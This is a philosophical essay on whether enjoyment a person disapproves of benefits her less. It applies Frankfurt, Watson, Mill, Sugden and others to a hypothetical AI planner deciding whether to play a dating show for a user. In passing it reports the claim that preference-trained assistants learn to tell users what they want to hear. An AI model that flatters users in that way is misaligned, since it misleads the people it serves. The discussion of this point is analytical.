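According to Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization*, the most influential theories of this general kind look instead to what people would want under better conditions. *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* (Bruckner, 2016) describes two of them. Richard Brandt would count the desires that survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his name for confronting desires with the relevant information. Peter Railton holds that a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning. Bruckner notes that Railton distinguished this notion from welfare, though other philosophers often treat it as an account of wellbeing.

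Under Brandt's test, Dana might lose her want for the show if she vividly understood how she would feel afterwards. She might equally lose her disapproval, if it rested on a mistaken belief about what television does to people. Railton's test depends on what a fully informed Dana would want tonight's Dana to want. This is a kind of second-order desire, but it belongs to a hypothetical Dana.

Heathwood argues that the desire theory does not need such tests. Suppose someone longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has become allergic to cherries. Brandt's theory can exclude the want because it would vanish if he knew about the allergy. Heathwood says eating the pie is good for him in itself but bad for him overall, because being ill will frustrate many of his other desires. Similarly, if the show would leave Dana too tired to enjoy tomorrow, the planner can count tomorrow's frustrations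 against it without asking what an ideal Dana would want.

He also borrows an objection from James Griffin, who might love caviar if he fully appreciated it but would get nothing from it now. Similarly, a Dana who had read everything might want a difficult modernist novel, but giving it to the actual Dana tonight would do her no good. Railton's version can avoid this, because the informed Dana is choosing for the actual one. But Heathwood points out that the informed Dana might despise her ignorant former self and wish her ill. Requiring her to want what is good for the actual Dana would make the account circular, since it is supposed to explain what is good for Dana.

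These objections apply to defining wellbeing by an ideal self's desires. The planner can still tell Dana how she felt after past evenings and then see which of her wants persist. *On the limits of idealized values* similarly doubts that an idealised self provides an authoritative standard, but accepts that people make mistakes about how to get what they already value. Dorsey is less willing to give up idealising. He argues that any theory that bases a person's good on her own attitudes has to idealise them in some way, though not in the way most such theories do.

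### Wants that bring no joy

Heathwood himself thinks the simple sum is probably false, because of another of Parfit's examples. A traveller meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wants her to be cured. They never meet again, and she is later cured without his knowledge. The sum implies that her cure makes the traveller's life go better. Mark Lukas, who defends an unrestricted desire theory in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* (2010), accepts this implication. Heathwood has suggested counting only fulfilments that enter or affect the person's experience. He acknowledges that, on this view, an affair would not harm the betrayed spouse if she never learned of it and it changed nothing else in her experience.

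People can also know that they have got what they wanted and feel no pleasure. Heathwood considers a recovering heroin addict who has come to find the ritual of injecting appealing in itself. He gives in and injects, but the drug has no effect. Heathwood counts the ritual as a small benefit, then subtracts for the addict's two frustrated desires, to get high and to not give in. The total is probably negative, and Heathwood reaches it without requiring that the addict approve of his wants.

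Pallies sets a stricter condition, on which a person's attitude to something makes it good for her only if she is disposed to take pleasure in it, and bad for her only if she is disposed to take displeasure in it. His example is Eva, who walks to work through a park because her parents taught her that this was better than walking through the city. She values the walks and believes they are good for her, but takes no pleasure in them. Pallies thinks she would lose nothing if she gradually stopped valuing them. The example is persuasive partly because Eva adopted her parents' view without thinking about it. It would be harder to say that she would lose nothing by giving up a value she had worked out for herself.

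Pallies's view is still not hedonism, because it counts the things a person takes pleasure in as good for her, in addition to the pleasure. Suppose Dana would hate her colleagues to know what she watches, and the planner leaks her viewing history to one of them, who never mentions it. Her evenings feel the same, so a hedonist would say the leak does not harm her, as would a desire theorist who counts only what affects her experience. On Pallies's view, the leak is bad for her even if she never finds out.

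## The view that the person's reflective verdict decides

The desire theory counts Dana's wish about the show as one more desire to add to the rest. This can seem odd, because the wish is about her other desires. If she has thought it over and concluded that she doesn't want to spend her evenings on dating shows, her conclusion arguably settles how much the craving should count. The philosophers who did most to develop this idea were writing about freedom and autonomy, so applying it to wellbeing requires a further argument.

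### Frankfurt on identifying with a desire

Frankfurt set out his account in a 1971 paper, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, which Watson (1982) reprinted in the anthology *Free Will*. The paper uses "desire" broadly. Someone can have a desire without feeling anything, without knowing about it, or while wanting something else more. Many desires therefore never lead to action. Frankfurt defines a person's will as the desire that moves her to act, or would do so.

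Frankfurt separates second-order desires from second-order volitions with the example of a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to know what their craving is like. The doctor wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, so he has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Frankfurt thinks having second-order volitions is essential to being a person, and he calls creatures that have desires but no such volitions "wantons". A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

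Frankfurt then compares two addicts with the same physical dependence. Each may want to take the drug and also want to refrain. The wanton addict has no preference about which desire wins. The unwilling addict wants his desire to refrain to win, but it always loses. He identifies himself with that desire and withdraws from the craving, so he can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. His will is not free, because it is not the will he wants.

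Dana's craving is far weaker than an addict's, but she has sided against it in a similar way. If she gives in and watches the show, nobody has forced her and she is doing something she wants to do, but she is not acting on the desire she wants to act on.

Dana's volition might still fall short of a reflective verdict. In a footnote to the 1971 paper, Frankfurt allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. If Dana formed hers out of irritation after a bad episode, she might abandon it once she thought it over.

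Critics, including Watson, have also asked why a second-order desire should have more authority than any other desire. Frankfurt later came to see identification as a kind of decision. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe his comparison with someone who checks a sum repeatedly until she decides that no more checking is needed, though she may later have reason to revise her answer. Dana could likewise settle on a verdict and still revise it later.

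Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, describes the desires people find in themselves as raw material. People usually accept these desires without noticing, and even weary resignation counts as acceptance. When they find a desire unacceptable, they may disown it and refuse to treat it as a reason for anything. Frankfurt imagines a sudden impulse to kill the son he loves. He thinks it would be preposterous to say that the impulse gave him a weak reason to do it, outweighed by stronger ones. Unlike an accepted desire, which has some place among a person's priorities, however low, a disowned desire has none. People are wholehearted when they want to be moved by the desire that moves them and have no conflicting desire at any higher level.

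Few people regard dating shows with that kind of horror. Many of the people Togans and McConnell surveyed described their guilty pleasure as a planned reward, which suggests that they had given it a place among their priorities. Others may be divided in their second-order desires too. Dana might want to be someone who reads in the evening and also someone who can relax without improving herself. Frankfurt warns that a person who hasn't resolved such a conflict risks having no second-order volition, in which case the planner would have no verdict to follow.

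### Gerald Dworkin on autonomy

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a related account in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), defining autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. In *Personal Autonomy* (1999), Vice examines an earlier formulation, which requires that a person identify with her desires after critical reflection and that she do so without influences that make the process alien to her. Vice argues that someone can meet both conditions and still lack autonomy.

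Defining autonomy as a capacity changes how a planner should treat a lapse. On the 1988 definition, Dana can watch the show every night and remain autonomous, as long as she can still ask whether she wants to live this way and try to change if she doesn't. If autonomy instead required identifying with every desire she acts on, she would not be autonomous whenever she watched the show against her wishes. The 1988 definition also doesn't tell her which desires to accept, so she could reflect on dating shows and decide that they suit her.

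Dworkin's condition about influence, which he called procedural independence, is also relevant to systems that reshape people's tastes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, his early work denied that people are autonomous if they identify with their motives only because others have influenced them in certain decisive ways. Suppose months of recommendations led Dana to love dating shows and also to approve of loving them. Hedonism and the simple desire theory would both tend to count this as an improvement, but Dworkin's condition gives a developer a reason to ask how she came to approve.

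### From autonomy to wellbeing

None of this yet shows that unendorsed enjoyment does a person less good. Frankfurt claims that a disowned desire gives her no reason to act, but she may still benefit from things she had no such reason to seek. Suppose Dana's sister puts the show on and Dana enjoys it. Her desire for the show did not move her to act, so she has not gone against her volition, and it's hard to see why the volition would make her enjoyment worth less.

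Frankfurt does connect self-acceptance with living well. He thinks the ability to stand back from oneself threatens wellbeing because it exposes people to ambivalence and a nagging dissatisfaction with themselves. Drawing on Spinoza, he calls accepting the motives one acts on a very good thing, though one that may come with terrible suffering. This makes inner harmony one good among others, so pleasure without it could still have value. Dana could also reach harmony by giving up her disapproval.

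The philosopher L. W. Sumner argues in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) that wellbeing is authentic happiness. By happiness he means being satisfied with one's life, in both judgement and feeling, and it is authentic if it is informed and the person's own. A woman whose husband is deceiving her may be happy in her marriage without being informed about it. Someone whose upbringing taught her to expect very little may be content by standards that aren't her own. Sumner thinks wellbeing depends on a person's own view of her life, and her satisfaction expresses that view only if she knows what she is judging and judges it by her own standards.

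This gives a developer a reason to look beyond pleasant feeling, but it doesn't by itself reduce the 7 that Dana gives the show. She knows what she is watching, and nobody has manipulated her into enjoying it. Sumner is also concerned with how satisfied people are with their lives, and Dana could disapprove of the show and still be satisfied with a life that includes it. Under his theory, the planner should ask how much such evenings affect her satisfaction with her life.

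David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) argues that to value something is to desire to desire it. Lewis's thoughtful addict desires a euphoric daze but hates having that desire, so he does not value the daze. Lewis was giving an account of value in general, but if one adds the premise that things benefit people only if they value them, the daze does the addict no good, however much he enjoys it.

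Lewis's test and Frankfurt's can give different results. Someone may be glad of her craving for a dating show because she and her friends laugh about it, but want not to act on it tonight. By Lewis's test she seems to value the show, although her volition is against watching it. Frankfurt's doctor would likewise value a drug he has no wish to take. A defender of Lewis could say that valuing something requires wanting the desire for its own sake, not for laughs or medical insight. Many harmless pleasures would still fail the test, since most people have never formed a desire to desire biscuits with their tea.

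### Volitional alignment in recommenders

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, applies Frankfurt's account to social media feeds. Brown calls the match between the desires people act on and those they endorse "volitional alignment", and treats it as one part of authenticity, alongside self-understanding. In one example, a lawyer chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She wants to practise law enough to do it every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire.

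Brown argues that current recommenders work against volitional alignment by design, because they rely mainly on behaviour. In a simplified ranking formula that Brown reproduces, a post's score is the sum of these terms:

- 1 × the probability of a like
- 3 × the probability of a comment
- 10 × the probability of a share
- 4 × the expected viewing time
- minus penalties for probable fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait

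The formula has no term for whether the user wants to be someone who watches such posts. If she stops at a video for twelve seconds, the system records twelve seconds whether she enjoyed it, watched it while thinking it a waste of time, hated it, or didn't watch because her spouse was talking to her.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) similarly complain in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preference data in general mix people's values with addiction, impulse and social pressure. Researchers have tried to correct for this by excluding choices made under addiction, or by adding preferences about preferences. The paper argues that these corrections depend on judgements from outside the data about which preferences to trust.

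These arguments establish that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a person's verdict, but not how often feeds go against it, since a system that ignores verdicts will still satisfy people who click on things they endorse. Brown cites, as evidence of a conflict, an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own screen time and kept using the limits into the final weeks. That suggests many people disapprove of at least some of their screen time, though it doesn't show which posts they would rather have missed.

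Volitional alignment would also be a poor wellbeing objective on its own, because a system could score perfectly by giving someone a joyless week that she fully endorsed. Anthropic, for example, shows that it cares about people's verdicts when it asks whether users would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on its Claude models. A developer who cares about these verdicts still has to decide how they should affect the value of a pleasure.

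### Source, discount or veto

One option makes approval the source of value, so an enjoyment adds to a person's wellbeing only if she approves of it. A less demanding option gives her a veto, so an enjoyment counts in full unless she disapproves of it, in which case it counts for nothing. A third option discounts the enjoyments she disapproves of, so they keep part of their value.

Suppose that on reflection Dana disapproves both of enjoying the show and of being moved to watch it, but approves of enjoying the novel. Sam would enjoy each as much as she would, but has never considered whether he approves of enjoying either. Leaving guilt aside, their scores are as follows.

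| Role of the verdict | Dana: show | Dana: novel | Sam: show | Sam: novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of value | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Veto | 0 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Discount that leaves 80% | 5.6 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Discount that leaves 40% | 2.8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Suppose a disowned pleasure keeps a share *d* of its value. The show then scores 7*d* and the novel scores 4, so the show wins only if *d* is greater than 4/7, or about 57%. This threshold is the ratio of the two enjoyments, so it changes with the alternative. It would rise to about 86% if Dana would enjoy the novel at 6, and fall to about 29% if she would enjoy it at only 2.

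Frankfurt, Dworkin and Sumner offer no figure for *d*. A developer might lower it as the disapproval gets stronger, for example by 10 percentage points for each point of disapproval. If Dana's disapproval is 5, the same strength as her volition, the show's value is halved to 3.5, which is below the alternative's 4. If she had rated her disapproval at 4, the show's value would have been 4.2, and it would have been chosen instead. Few people could rate their own disapproval that precisely.

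A veto avoids the need for a figure, but it lets a slight disapproval cancel a large pleasure. A widow might laugh at a dinner a month after the funeral and disapprove of herself for laughing so soon. It is hard to believe the laughter did her no good.

A veto could also rule out the activity itself, which matters when the alternative is unpleasant. Suppose Dana's only other option is doing her tax return, which scores −2. If the veto only cancels her pleasure, the show scores 0 and the planner still chooses it, but if the veto rules out the show, the planner has to choose the tax return. Frankfurt's later account is closer to the second kind of veto, since a disowned desire gets no place among a person's priorities. But he is describing how people treat their own desires, which leaves open what a planner may do on their behalf.

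### Counting one disapproval twice

These sums change if the planner also subtracts guilt. If Dana's guilt stays at 4 all evening, the show scores 7*d* − 4, which is at most 3, so the novel scores higher even without a discount. If her guilt averages *g* over the evening, the show scores higher only if *d* is greater than (4 + *g*)/7. Fifteen minutes of guilt at 4 during a two-hour show averages 0.5, which raises the threshold for *d* from 57% to 64%.

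Applying both penalties may count the same disapproval twice. Suppose Dana's guilt is just how her verdict feels, and *d* is 80%. The discount alone leaves the show ahead, 5.6 to 4, but subtracting the guilt as well puts it behind, 1.6 to 4. A defender can reply that one cause may have two bad effects. A burst pipe can ruin the carpet and raise the water bill, and the owner is right to count both. Similarly, Dana's disapproval may make the evening less pleasant and also make the pleasure worth less to her.

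Whether this reply works depends on the reason for the discount. If the developer discounts disowned pleasures because people enjoy them less, the discount is a mistake, since Dana's 7 already allows for that. Suppose instead that the developer asks people how much a guilty pleasure is worth compared with an innocent one, and they say 60%. The show would then be worth 4.2. But their answer probably allows for the guilt already, so subtracting 4 more would count the guilt twice and leave the show at 0.2.

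A better way to set the discount is to consider someone who calmly disapproves of a show she enjoys and feels no guilt. Any discount that seems right for her must be for the disapproval alone, and the planner can then subtract guilt separately for people who feel it. If no discount seems right for her, one probably seemed right in Dana's case only because of Dana's guilt.

### Infants, animals and people without a verdict

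Heathwood's point about animals counts against the source view too. Frankfurt classes all non-human animals that have desires, and all very young children, as wantons, so on the source view a baby laughing in the bath and a dog rolling on the grass would gain nothing from their pleasure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists have also judged people with certain cognitive disabilities to be non-autonomous. Even where that judgement is correct, it is no reason to think their pleasures do them no good.

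Someone could propose separate theories, on which pleasure benefits creatures that cannot reflect, but only approved pleasure benefits those that can. A girl who had always enjoyed her baths would then stop benefiting from them when she became able to reflect on her desires, and would start again only once she approved of baths.

Adults often have no reflective verdict either. Frankfurt allows that they sometimes act wantonly, on desires about which they have no second-order volitions. One objection to his view, in other lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that an adult with no second-order volitions at all would still seem to be a person. Sam's enjoyment of the show looks like a benefit to him even though he has never thought about whether he endorses it.

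A defender of the source view might count the verdict Sam would give if someone asked him, but the question may shape the answer. Brown suggests that the lawyer might have become frustrated with her career only after a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer. People sometimes also need to encounter something before they can form a view of it. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. A system that showed her only what she had already endorsed might never have recommended those series.

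Frankfurt's later account treats acceptance as the default, which suggests another defence. If Sam accepts his enjoyment simply by not objecting to it, it has the approval it needs. But approval in this sense is little more than the absence of disapproval, so for adults the source view would give the same scores as a veto.

A better reply is that disapproval can block value even though approval isn't needed to create it. An allergy can stop a food from nourishing someone, but the lack of an allergy isn't what makes the food nourish other people. On this view, the baby, the dog and Sam all get the full benefit of their pleasures, while Dana gets less benefit from hers, or none. This fits Frankfurt's remark that the capacity for reflection gives us freedom but also threatens our wellbeing.

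The reply shows that pleasure can benefit infants and animals even if a person's disapproval vetoes or discounts the value of their own pleasure. It doesn't prove that disapproval blocks any of that value, and people who agree with Heathwood about the addict will see no reason for a discount.

The planner could ask Dana to compare evenings that involve no guilt. Suppose she would trade an evening she disapproves of and enjoys at 7 for one she approves of and enjoys at 5, but not for one she approves of and enjoys at only 4. If she is judging only what is good for her, her answers imply that *d* is between 4/7 (57%) and 5/7 (71%), and the show would narrowly beat the novel on a night when she felt no guilt.

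## The view that the person's own choice should settle it

If the planner asks Dana to trade one evening for another, it is still scoring her pleasures. It could stop scoring them, give her what she asks for and make it easy for her to ask for something else. If she asks for the dating show, she gets it, and she weighs the enjoyment against the guilt herself. The planner can still mention the novel or, if she wants to know, tell her how she felt after last week's episodes.

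The classic defence of this position is Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that where an adult's conduct affects nobody else, other people may advise her, even insistently, but she is the final judge. He wrote that even the most ordinary person has far better means of knowing her own feelings and circumstances than anyone else. Outsiders must rely on general assumptions, which may be wrong, or right about most people but wrong about her. Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference in private conduct was that the public would probably interfere wrongly, and in the wrong place. The German campaign against "reading addiction" seems to support this.

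People also differ. Mill pointed out that a man can't get boots that fit unless they are made to his measure or he has a warehouse to choose from, and asked whether it is any easier to fit him with a life.

An AI planner somewhat weakens both arguments. With years of Dana's records, it might predict how she will feel on Thursday better than she can, and it could plan an evening to suit her instead of applying a general rule about television. But Mill also thought that choosing is valuable whether or not people choose well. He argued that people exercise judgement only when they choose, and that mental powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He allowed that someone might follow a good path without using these powers, but asked what she would then be worth as a human being. Even if the planner chose perfectly for Dana every night, she would lose practice in using her own judgement.

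This argument is stronger for choosing a career than for choosing how to spend a Tuesday evening. Dana may prefer to save her judgement for work and leave her evenings to the planner, which is also her choice. The argument also counts against blocking the show for her, because Mill's list of the powers people need includes the self-control to hold to a decision, and Dana doesn't use hers if the planner hides the show.

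Mill thought people owe one another encouragement to prefer the better to the worse, including in matters of taste. On his view the planner could recommend the novel every night, as long as Dana could ignore it.

### Sugden on the rational inner self

Many behavioural economists would let a planner steer Dana's choices on the grounds that she would thank the planner. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein said they wanted to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden, in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), interprets these judgements as usually meaning the decisions people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. He thinks this assumes a rational agent with stable preferences inside an error-prone psychological shell, and that nobody has given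 a psychological account of this agent.

His example is a cafeteria where customers' choices depend on how the manager arranges the food. If the manager tries to arrange it so that people choose as they would without errors, even customers who make no errors may choose differently under different arrangements. In that case, there is no hidden preference for her to recover.

The same may be true of Dana. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden suggests that people's sense of what matters depends on context as much as their tastes do. Dana may be thinking at midday about how she spends her life and in the evening about whether the shy contestant will get a third date, and neither concern has to be more truly hers. Sugden also denies that people become autonomous by endorsing their desires from a higher level, as Frankfurt and Dworkin suggested. For him, autonomy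 is a person's sense of being in control of what she does, so Dana's second-order volition has no special authority.

Sugden's book *The Community of Advantage* (2018) uses opportunity as its standard where other economists use welfare. His example is a 30-year-old choosing a pension. She can see that a larger pension is better than a smaller one without knowing whether she will want a world cruise, care for dementia or a large bequest to stray dogs. A financial adviser can tell her so without judging what matters in her life. By this reasoning, a developer can serve Dana by giving her easy access to a wider range of evenings, without deciding which of them is best.

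One can reject the idea of a rational inner self without concluding that the person's own choice should settle the matter. *Banishing the inner econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* also gives up on recovering stable preferences, but defends another standard for judging when people choose badly. In *Taking psychology seriously*, Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian (2025) call Sugden's opportunity criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient. They draw on self-determination theory, which stresses people's need to feel competent and in control. Sugden answered an earlier criticism of this kind by saying that a person can consider her sense of agency when she chooses, much as she would consider her health.

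### Noon and nine o'clock

Suppose Dana asks the planner at noon to block tonight's show, and at nine she asks for it back. Telling the planner to do what she asks doesn't settle what it should do, because she has made both requests. Telling it to give her more opportunity doesn't settle it either, because letting her block the show gives her an extra option at noon and takes one away at nine.

Sugden concedes that he wrote relatively little in his book about people who admit to a self-control problem, and that he may have been too casual in doubting that many exist. His doubts rest on a thought experiment about Jane, who is overweight and usually picks the cream cake over the fruit. She might say that she can't resist it, but she might also say that she doesn't much want to live to a great age, or that her grandparents were fat and still lived to one. Even if she has resolved to eat less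 cake, she might say that she doesn't believe in being obsessive about her resolutions. If she says this calmly, away from the counter, an observer can't claim that eating the cake goes against her own judgement.

In reply, Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, reported that 70% of about 200 people surveyed online said they had a self-control issue. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, objected that the question covered any issue in any part of life, however small, and opened with the statement that many people believe they have one. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrain them. He cites a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, whose customers used a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. That comes to at most 6% of users in a year, even if nobody locked an account twice. By contrast, most participants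 in the screen-time experiment that Brown cites limited themselves. The gap may reflect the different activities or the different tools, so we can't infer much from either result about how many people would want a dating show blocked.

Some people do want restraint. Thaler once took a bowl of cashews away from dinner guests who were spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him. Sugden accepts that these guests wanted the bowl removed, though they could still have walked into the kitchen for the nuts.

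Dana's request at noon is a standing instruction about how the planner should treat her later requests. The planner could follow her latest request or hold her to the earlier instruction. It could also enforce the instruction with a delay, or with an easy exit such as a button labelled "play it anyway". Which it should do depends on why she asks for the show at nine.

| Rule | She still wishes she wouldn't watch, but craves the show | She has changed her mind and wants an evening off |
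|---|---|---|
| Latest request wins | Watches at nine, against her own wish | Watches at nine |
| Earlier rule wins | Doesn't watch, as she wished | Can't watch, though she no longer wants the block |
| Earlier rule wins, with a 40-minute delay | Watches at 9.40 if the craving lasts | Watches at 9.40 |
| Earlier rule wins, with an easy exit | Sees a reminder, then probably watches | Sees a reminder, then watches |

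The planner receives the same request in both columns. Unless it can tell a lapse from a change of mind, it has to apply the same rule to both.

The advantage of letting the latest request win is that Dana knows at nine how her day went, whereas at noon she was guessing. But this makes her noon instruction a reminder at best. If she knows that she gives in every time, she has no reason to give the instruction, and the planner doesn't give her a kind of help she wanted.

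An unbreakable block has the opposite fault. Mill considers an extreme case in *On Liberty*, arguing that the law should not recognise a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. We respect people's choices for the sake of their liberty, and a principle of liberty cannot require that someone be "free not to be free". A blocked evening is much less serious than slavery, and Dana can probably find the show on her phone, but Mill thought his reasons applied much more widely. He doubted that any agreements, except perhaps those about money, should leave people no liberty at all to back out. He also reported Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements to provide personal services should be binding only for a limited time. One reason Mill gives for keeping a promise is that someone else has made plans around it, but nobody has made plans around Dana's block.

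A supporter of the block might point to another of Mill's examples. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk of harm, Mill would warn him and let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. Dana at nine may be absorbed in wanting the show. But if an ordinary craving counted as absorption, the exception would cover most of what people do for fun.

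The delay gives Dana something at both times, but whether it works depends on how her craving changes while she waits. Suppose her want for the show is 7 at nine o'clock and falls by a point every ten minutes, while her want for the novel stays at 4. After 20 minutes she would still prefer the show, by 5 to 4, so a delay of that length would only use up part of her evening. After 40 minutes she would prefer the novel, by 4 to 3. If waiting strengthened her craving, no delay would work.

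Someone therefore has to set the length of the delay, and a developer who sets it partly decides which request matters more. It would fit this view better if Dana set the length herself at noon, and if the instruction lapsed after a month unless she renewed it. Even then, she could ask the planner at nine to cancel both the delay and the block. If it agrees, her latest request decides the outcome, and if it refuses, her earlier request holds for 40 minutes. Refusing seems defensible, because Dana loses only 40 minutes if she has really changed her mind and gets the help she asked for if she hasn't. A month-long block that she couldn't cancel would be much harder to defend.

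### An opt-in wellbeing mode

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose something similar for AI assistants built on language models. They argue that training these assistants largely on which of several replies people prefer, as developers do, rewards telling users what they want to hear. They call on every provider to offer at least one widely accessible mode that users can opt into, and that the provider trains and tests for long-term wellbeing. The ordinary mode could stay as the default. One of their examples is someone who enjoys scrolling through social media with a snack, while knowing that it isn't good for them in the long run. They do not report a trial of such a mode.

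Today an assistant succeeds if the user approves of its reply straight away. In the proposed mode, the provider would look at what happened days or weeks later. It would ask users who had agreed to follow-up questions whether, for example, they regretted a decision or had made progress towards their goals. The user's own wellbeing would remain central, but the provider would also set limits on harm to other people and on damage to the shared body of facts, and would check whether the assistant challenges some groups more than others.

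Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks the matter through with them, or a "coach" that challenges them. An assistant that pushes back would have to give a short reason, based on the evidence or on goals the user has stated. The user could always override it, change the goal or switch roles, and the provider would have to disclose the aim of each role.

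Suppose Dana picks coach mode at noon. When she asks for the show at nine, the planner reminds her that she meant to read and asks whether she still wants to. She says no, and it plays the show. She can always override the planner's objection, so her latest request decides what plays. This helps if she only needs a reminder. If she needs the show out of reach for 40 minutes, she will also have to ask for a delay, and the planner will have to enforce it.

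The mode also brings back a wellbeing objective, which this view was supposed to avoid, because a provider that trains an assistant to reduce regret has decided that regret matters. Sugden could accept the mode as one more option for Dana, but her choosing it wouldn't show that the provider had measured her wellbeing correctly.

Opting in also moves the conflict between what Dana wants at noon and what she wants at nine to the day she signs up. She might choose the coach on 2 January, or at one in the morning after six episodes, and she might refuse it on a Friday with friends on the sofa. Either choice would affect hundreds of later evenings. Her freedom to switch makes a mistake less serious, but it doesn't show which of these moments the planner should have taken as her decision.

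### Whether a default can be neutral

Anderson and colleagues accept that an opt-in mode can still be paternalistic, because defaults, labels and interface design steer people. Calling one mode "wellbeing", for instance, suggests that the others are bad for you. They want audits to cover defaults, labels and interface design too.

Sunstein illustrates the problem with Mary, whose health insurance starts on a default plan chosen by someone else. She prefers the cheap Bronze plan if that is the default, and the expensive Gold plan if that is the default. Asking Mary afterwards whether she is happy can't show which default was better, because she will say yes either way. Sunstein concludes that designers then have to look directly at people's welfare, or at what well-informed people pick when they have to make an active choice. Sugden replies that Mary's kind of contentment may not last. A patient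 who agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses the benefits may wish he had refused once he reads a website that stresses the risks.

Dana's planner faces this whenever an episode ends. It can start the next one, stop, or ask her, but asking may remind her of her guilt. If it makes her choose a setting on the first day, the order and names of the options may still affect her choice. Following what well-informed viewers choose would suit the average viewer but might not suit her.

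So no default is neutral in the sense of having no influence on Dana. A developer can still make every default easy to leave, and can check this by counting the steps needed to leave it. That protects Dana's opportunities, but it doesn't show that the default suits her, since Mary was able to switch plans but never wanted to.

It also matters who sets the default. Mill was unsure how free people should be to profit from encouraging others in a vice. He called alcohol sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness "a real evil", and thought it justified the state in restricting them and requiring guarantees. A company that earns money for every hour Dana watches has a similar interest in starting the next episode. She would have more reason to trust its default if it earned just as much when she picked up the novel instead.

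## Whether guilt and disapproval speak for the person

A planner that leaves the choice to Dana still has to interpret her guilt, for instance when deciding whether to mention the novel. Defenders of the reflective verdict go further by giving her enjoyment less weight, or none, because she disapproves of it. They therefore need to show that her disapproval represents her better than her craving does.

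### Why stop at the second level?

On Frankfurt's account, Dana's second-order volition shows which of her desires she identifies with. But she can also have desires about that volition. She might have a third-order desire to be less strict with herself about television, and then suspect that this desire is only an excuse. If each desire needs approval from the level above, the approvals never end, but if the second level needs no approval, it is unclear why the first level does.

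Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, argued that levels of desire can't explain what makes some desires a person's own, as Frankfurt wanted them to. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. Someone could be indifferent to which of her second-order desires wins, just as Frankfurt's wanton is indifferent to which first-order desire wins.

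Frankfurt had seen the problem in 1971. He wrote that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep people from forming desires of ever higher orders, but that a decisive commitment to a first-order desire settles the matter for every level. Watson found this arbitrary if the commitment is only a refusal to form further desires about one's desires. And if the commitment is what gives a desire its authority, the higher levels are unnecessary, because Dana could commit herself to reading tonight without forming any desire about her desires.

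Frankfurt replied by comparing commitment to checking a sum. According to *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016), he admitted that his notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure" but denied that it was arbitrary. He argued that a person can reasonably stop checking once her results agree and she expects no conflict from further checks. In 1992 Frankfurt added the idea of satisfaction, a state in which nothing in a person inclines her to change her condition. Dana would then need only a verdict she has no urge to revise, not an endless series of approvals.

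This does stop the regress, since people do settle questions about what they want, but it doesn't show that a settled verdict deserves authority. Someone who learned at school that 7 × 8 is 54 will get the same answer every time she checks, without any doubt. A viewer who grew up hearing that only stupid people watch television may be just as settled in her disapproval. In his later lectures, Frankfurt argues that people take responsibility for their characters by identifying with some of their attitudes now, however they acquired them. On that view, the source of her disapproval doesn't count against it.

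His account doesn't automatically favour guilt, though. The lectures compare some thoughts and feelings to twitches, because they happen to a person without expressing what she really thinks or wants. A pang of guilt can be like that, so someone who approves of spending her evening watching a dating show may disown the guilt rather than her enjoyment of the show.

### Watson's answer: values instead of levels

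Watson distinguishes what people value from what they merely desire. Following Plato, he treats valuing something as judging it to be good, and he thinks such judgements can move people to act without a further desire. People usually ask first what is worth doing, not which of their desires they should act on. If Dana concludes that reading is a better use of her evening, the same reasons will lead her to want her desire to read to be the one she acts on. Her second-order volition then follows from her judgement about how to spend the evening.

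Desires can differ from values in two ways. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, although he sees nothing good in it. More often, people want something out of proportion to the value they place on it. Dana may value the show because it makes her laugh, and still want it more than she thinks it deserves. Giving a pleasure no value seems to suit the squash player's case better than Dana's, where it would be more natural to give the pleasure less value.

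Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends that she would set out "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He concedes that few people have a coherent plan of life, but thinks everyone has some aims and principles they would defend. The regress ends because a person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of others, so she can't reject them all at once and still have a point of view.

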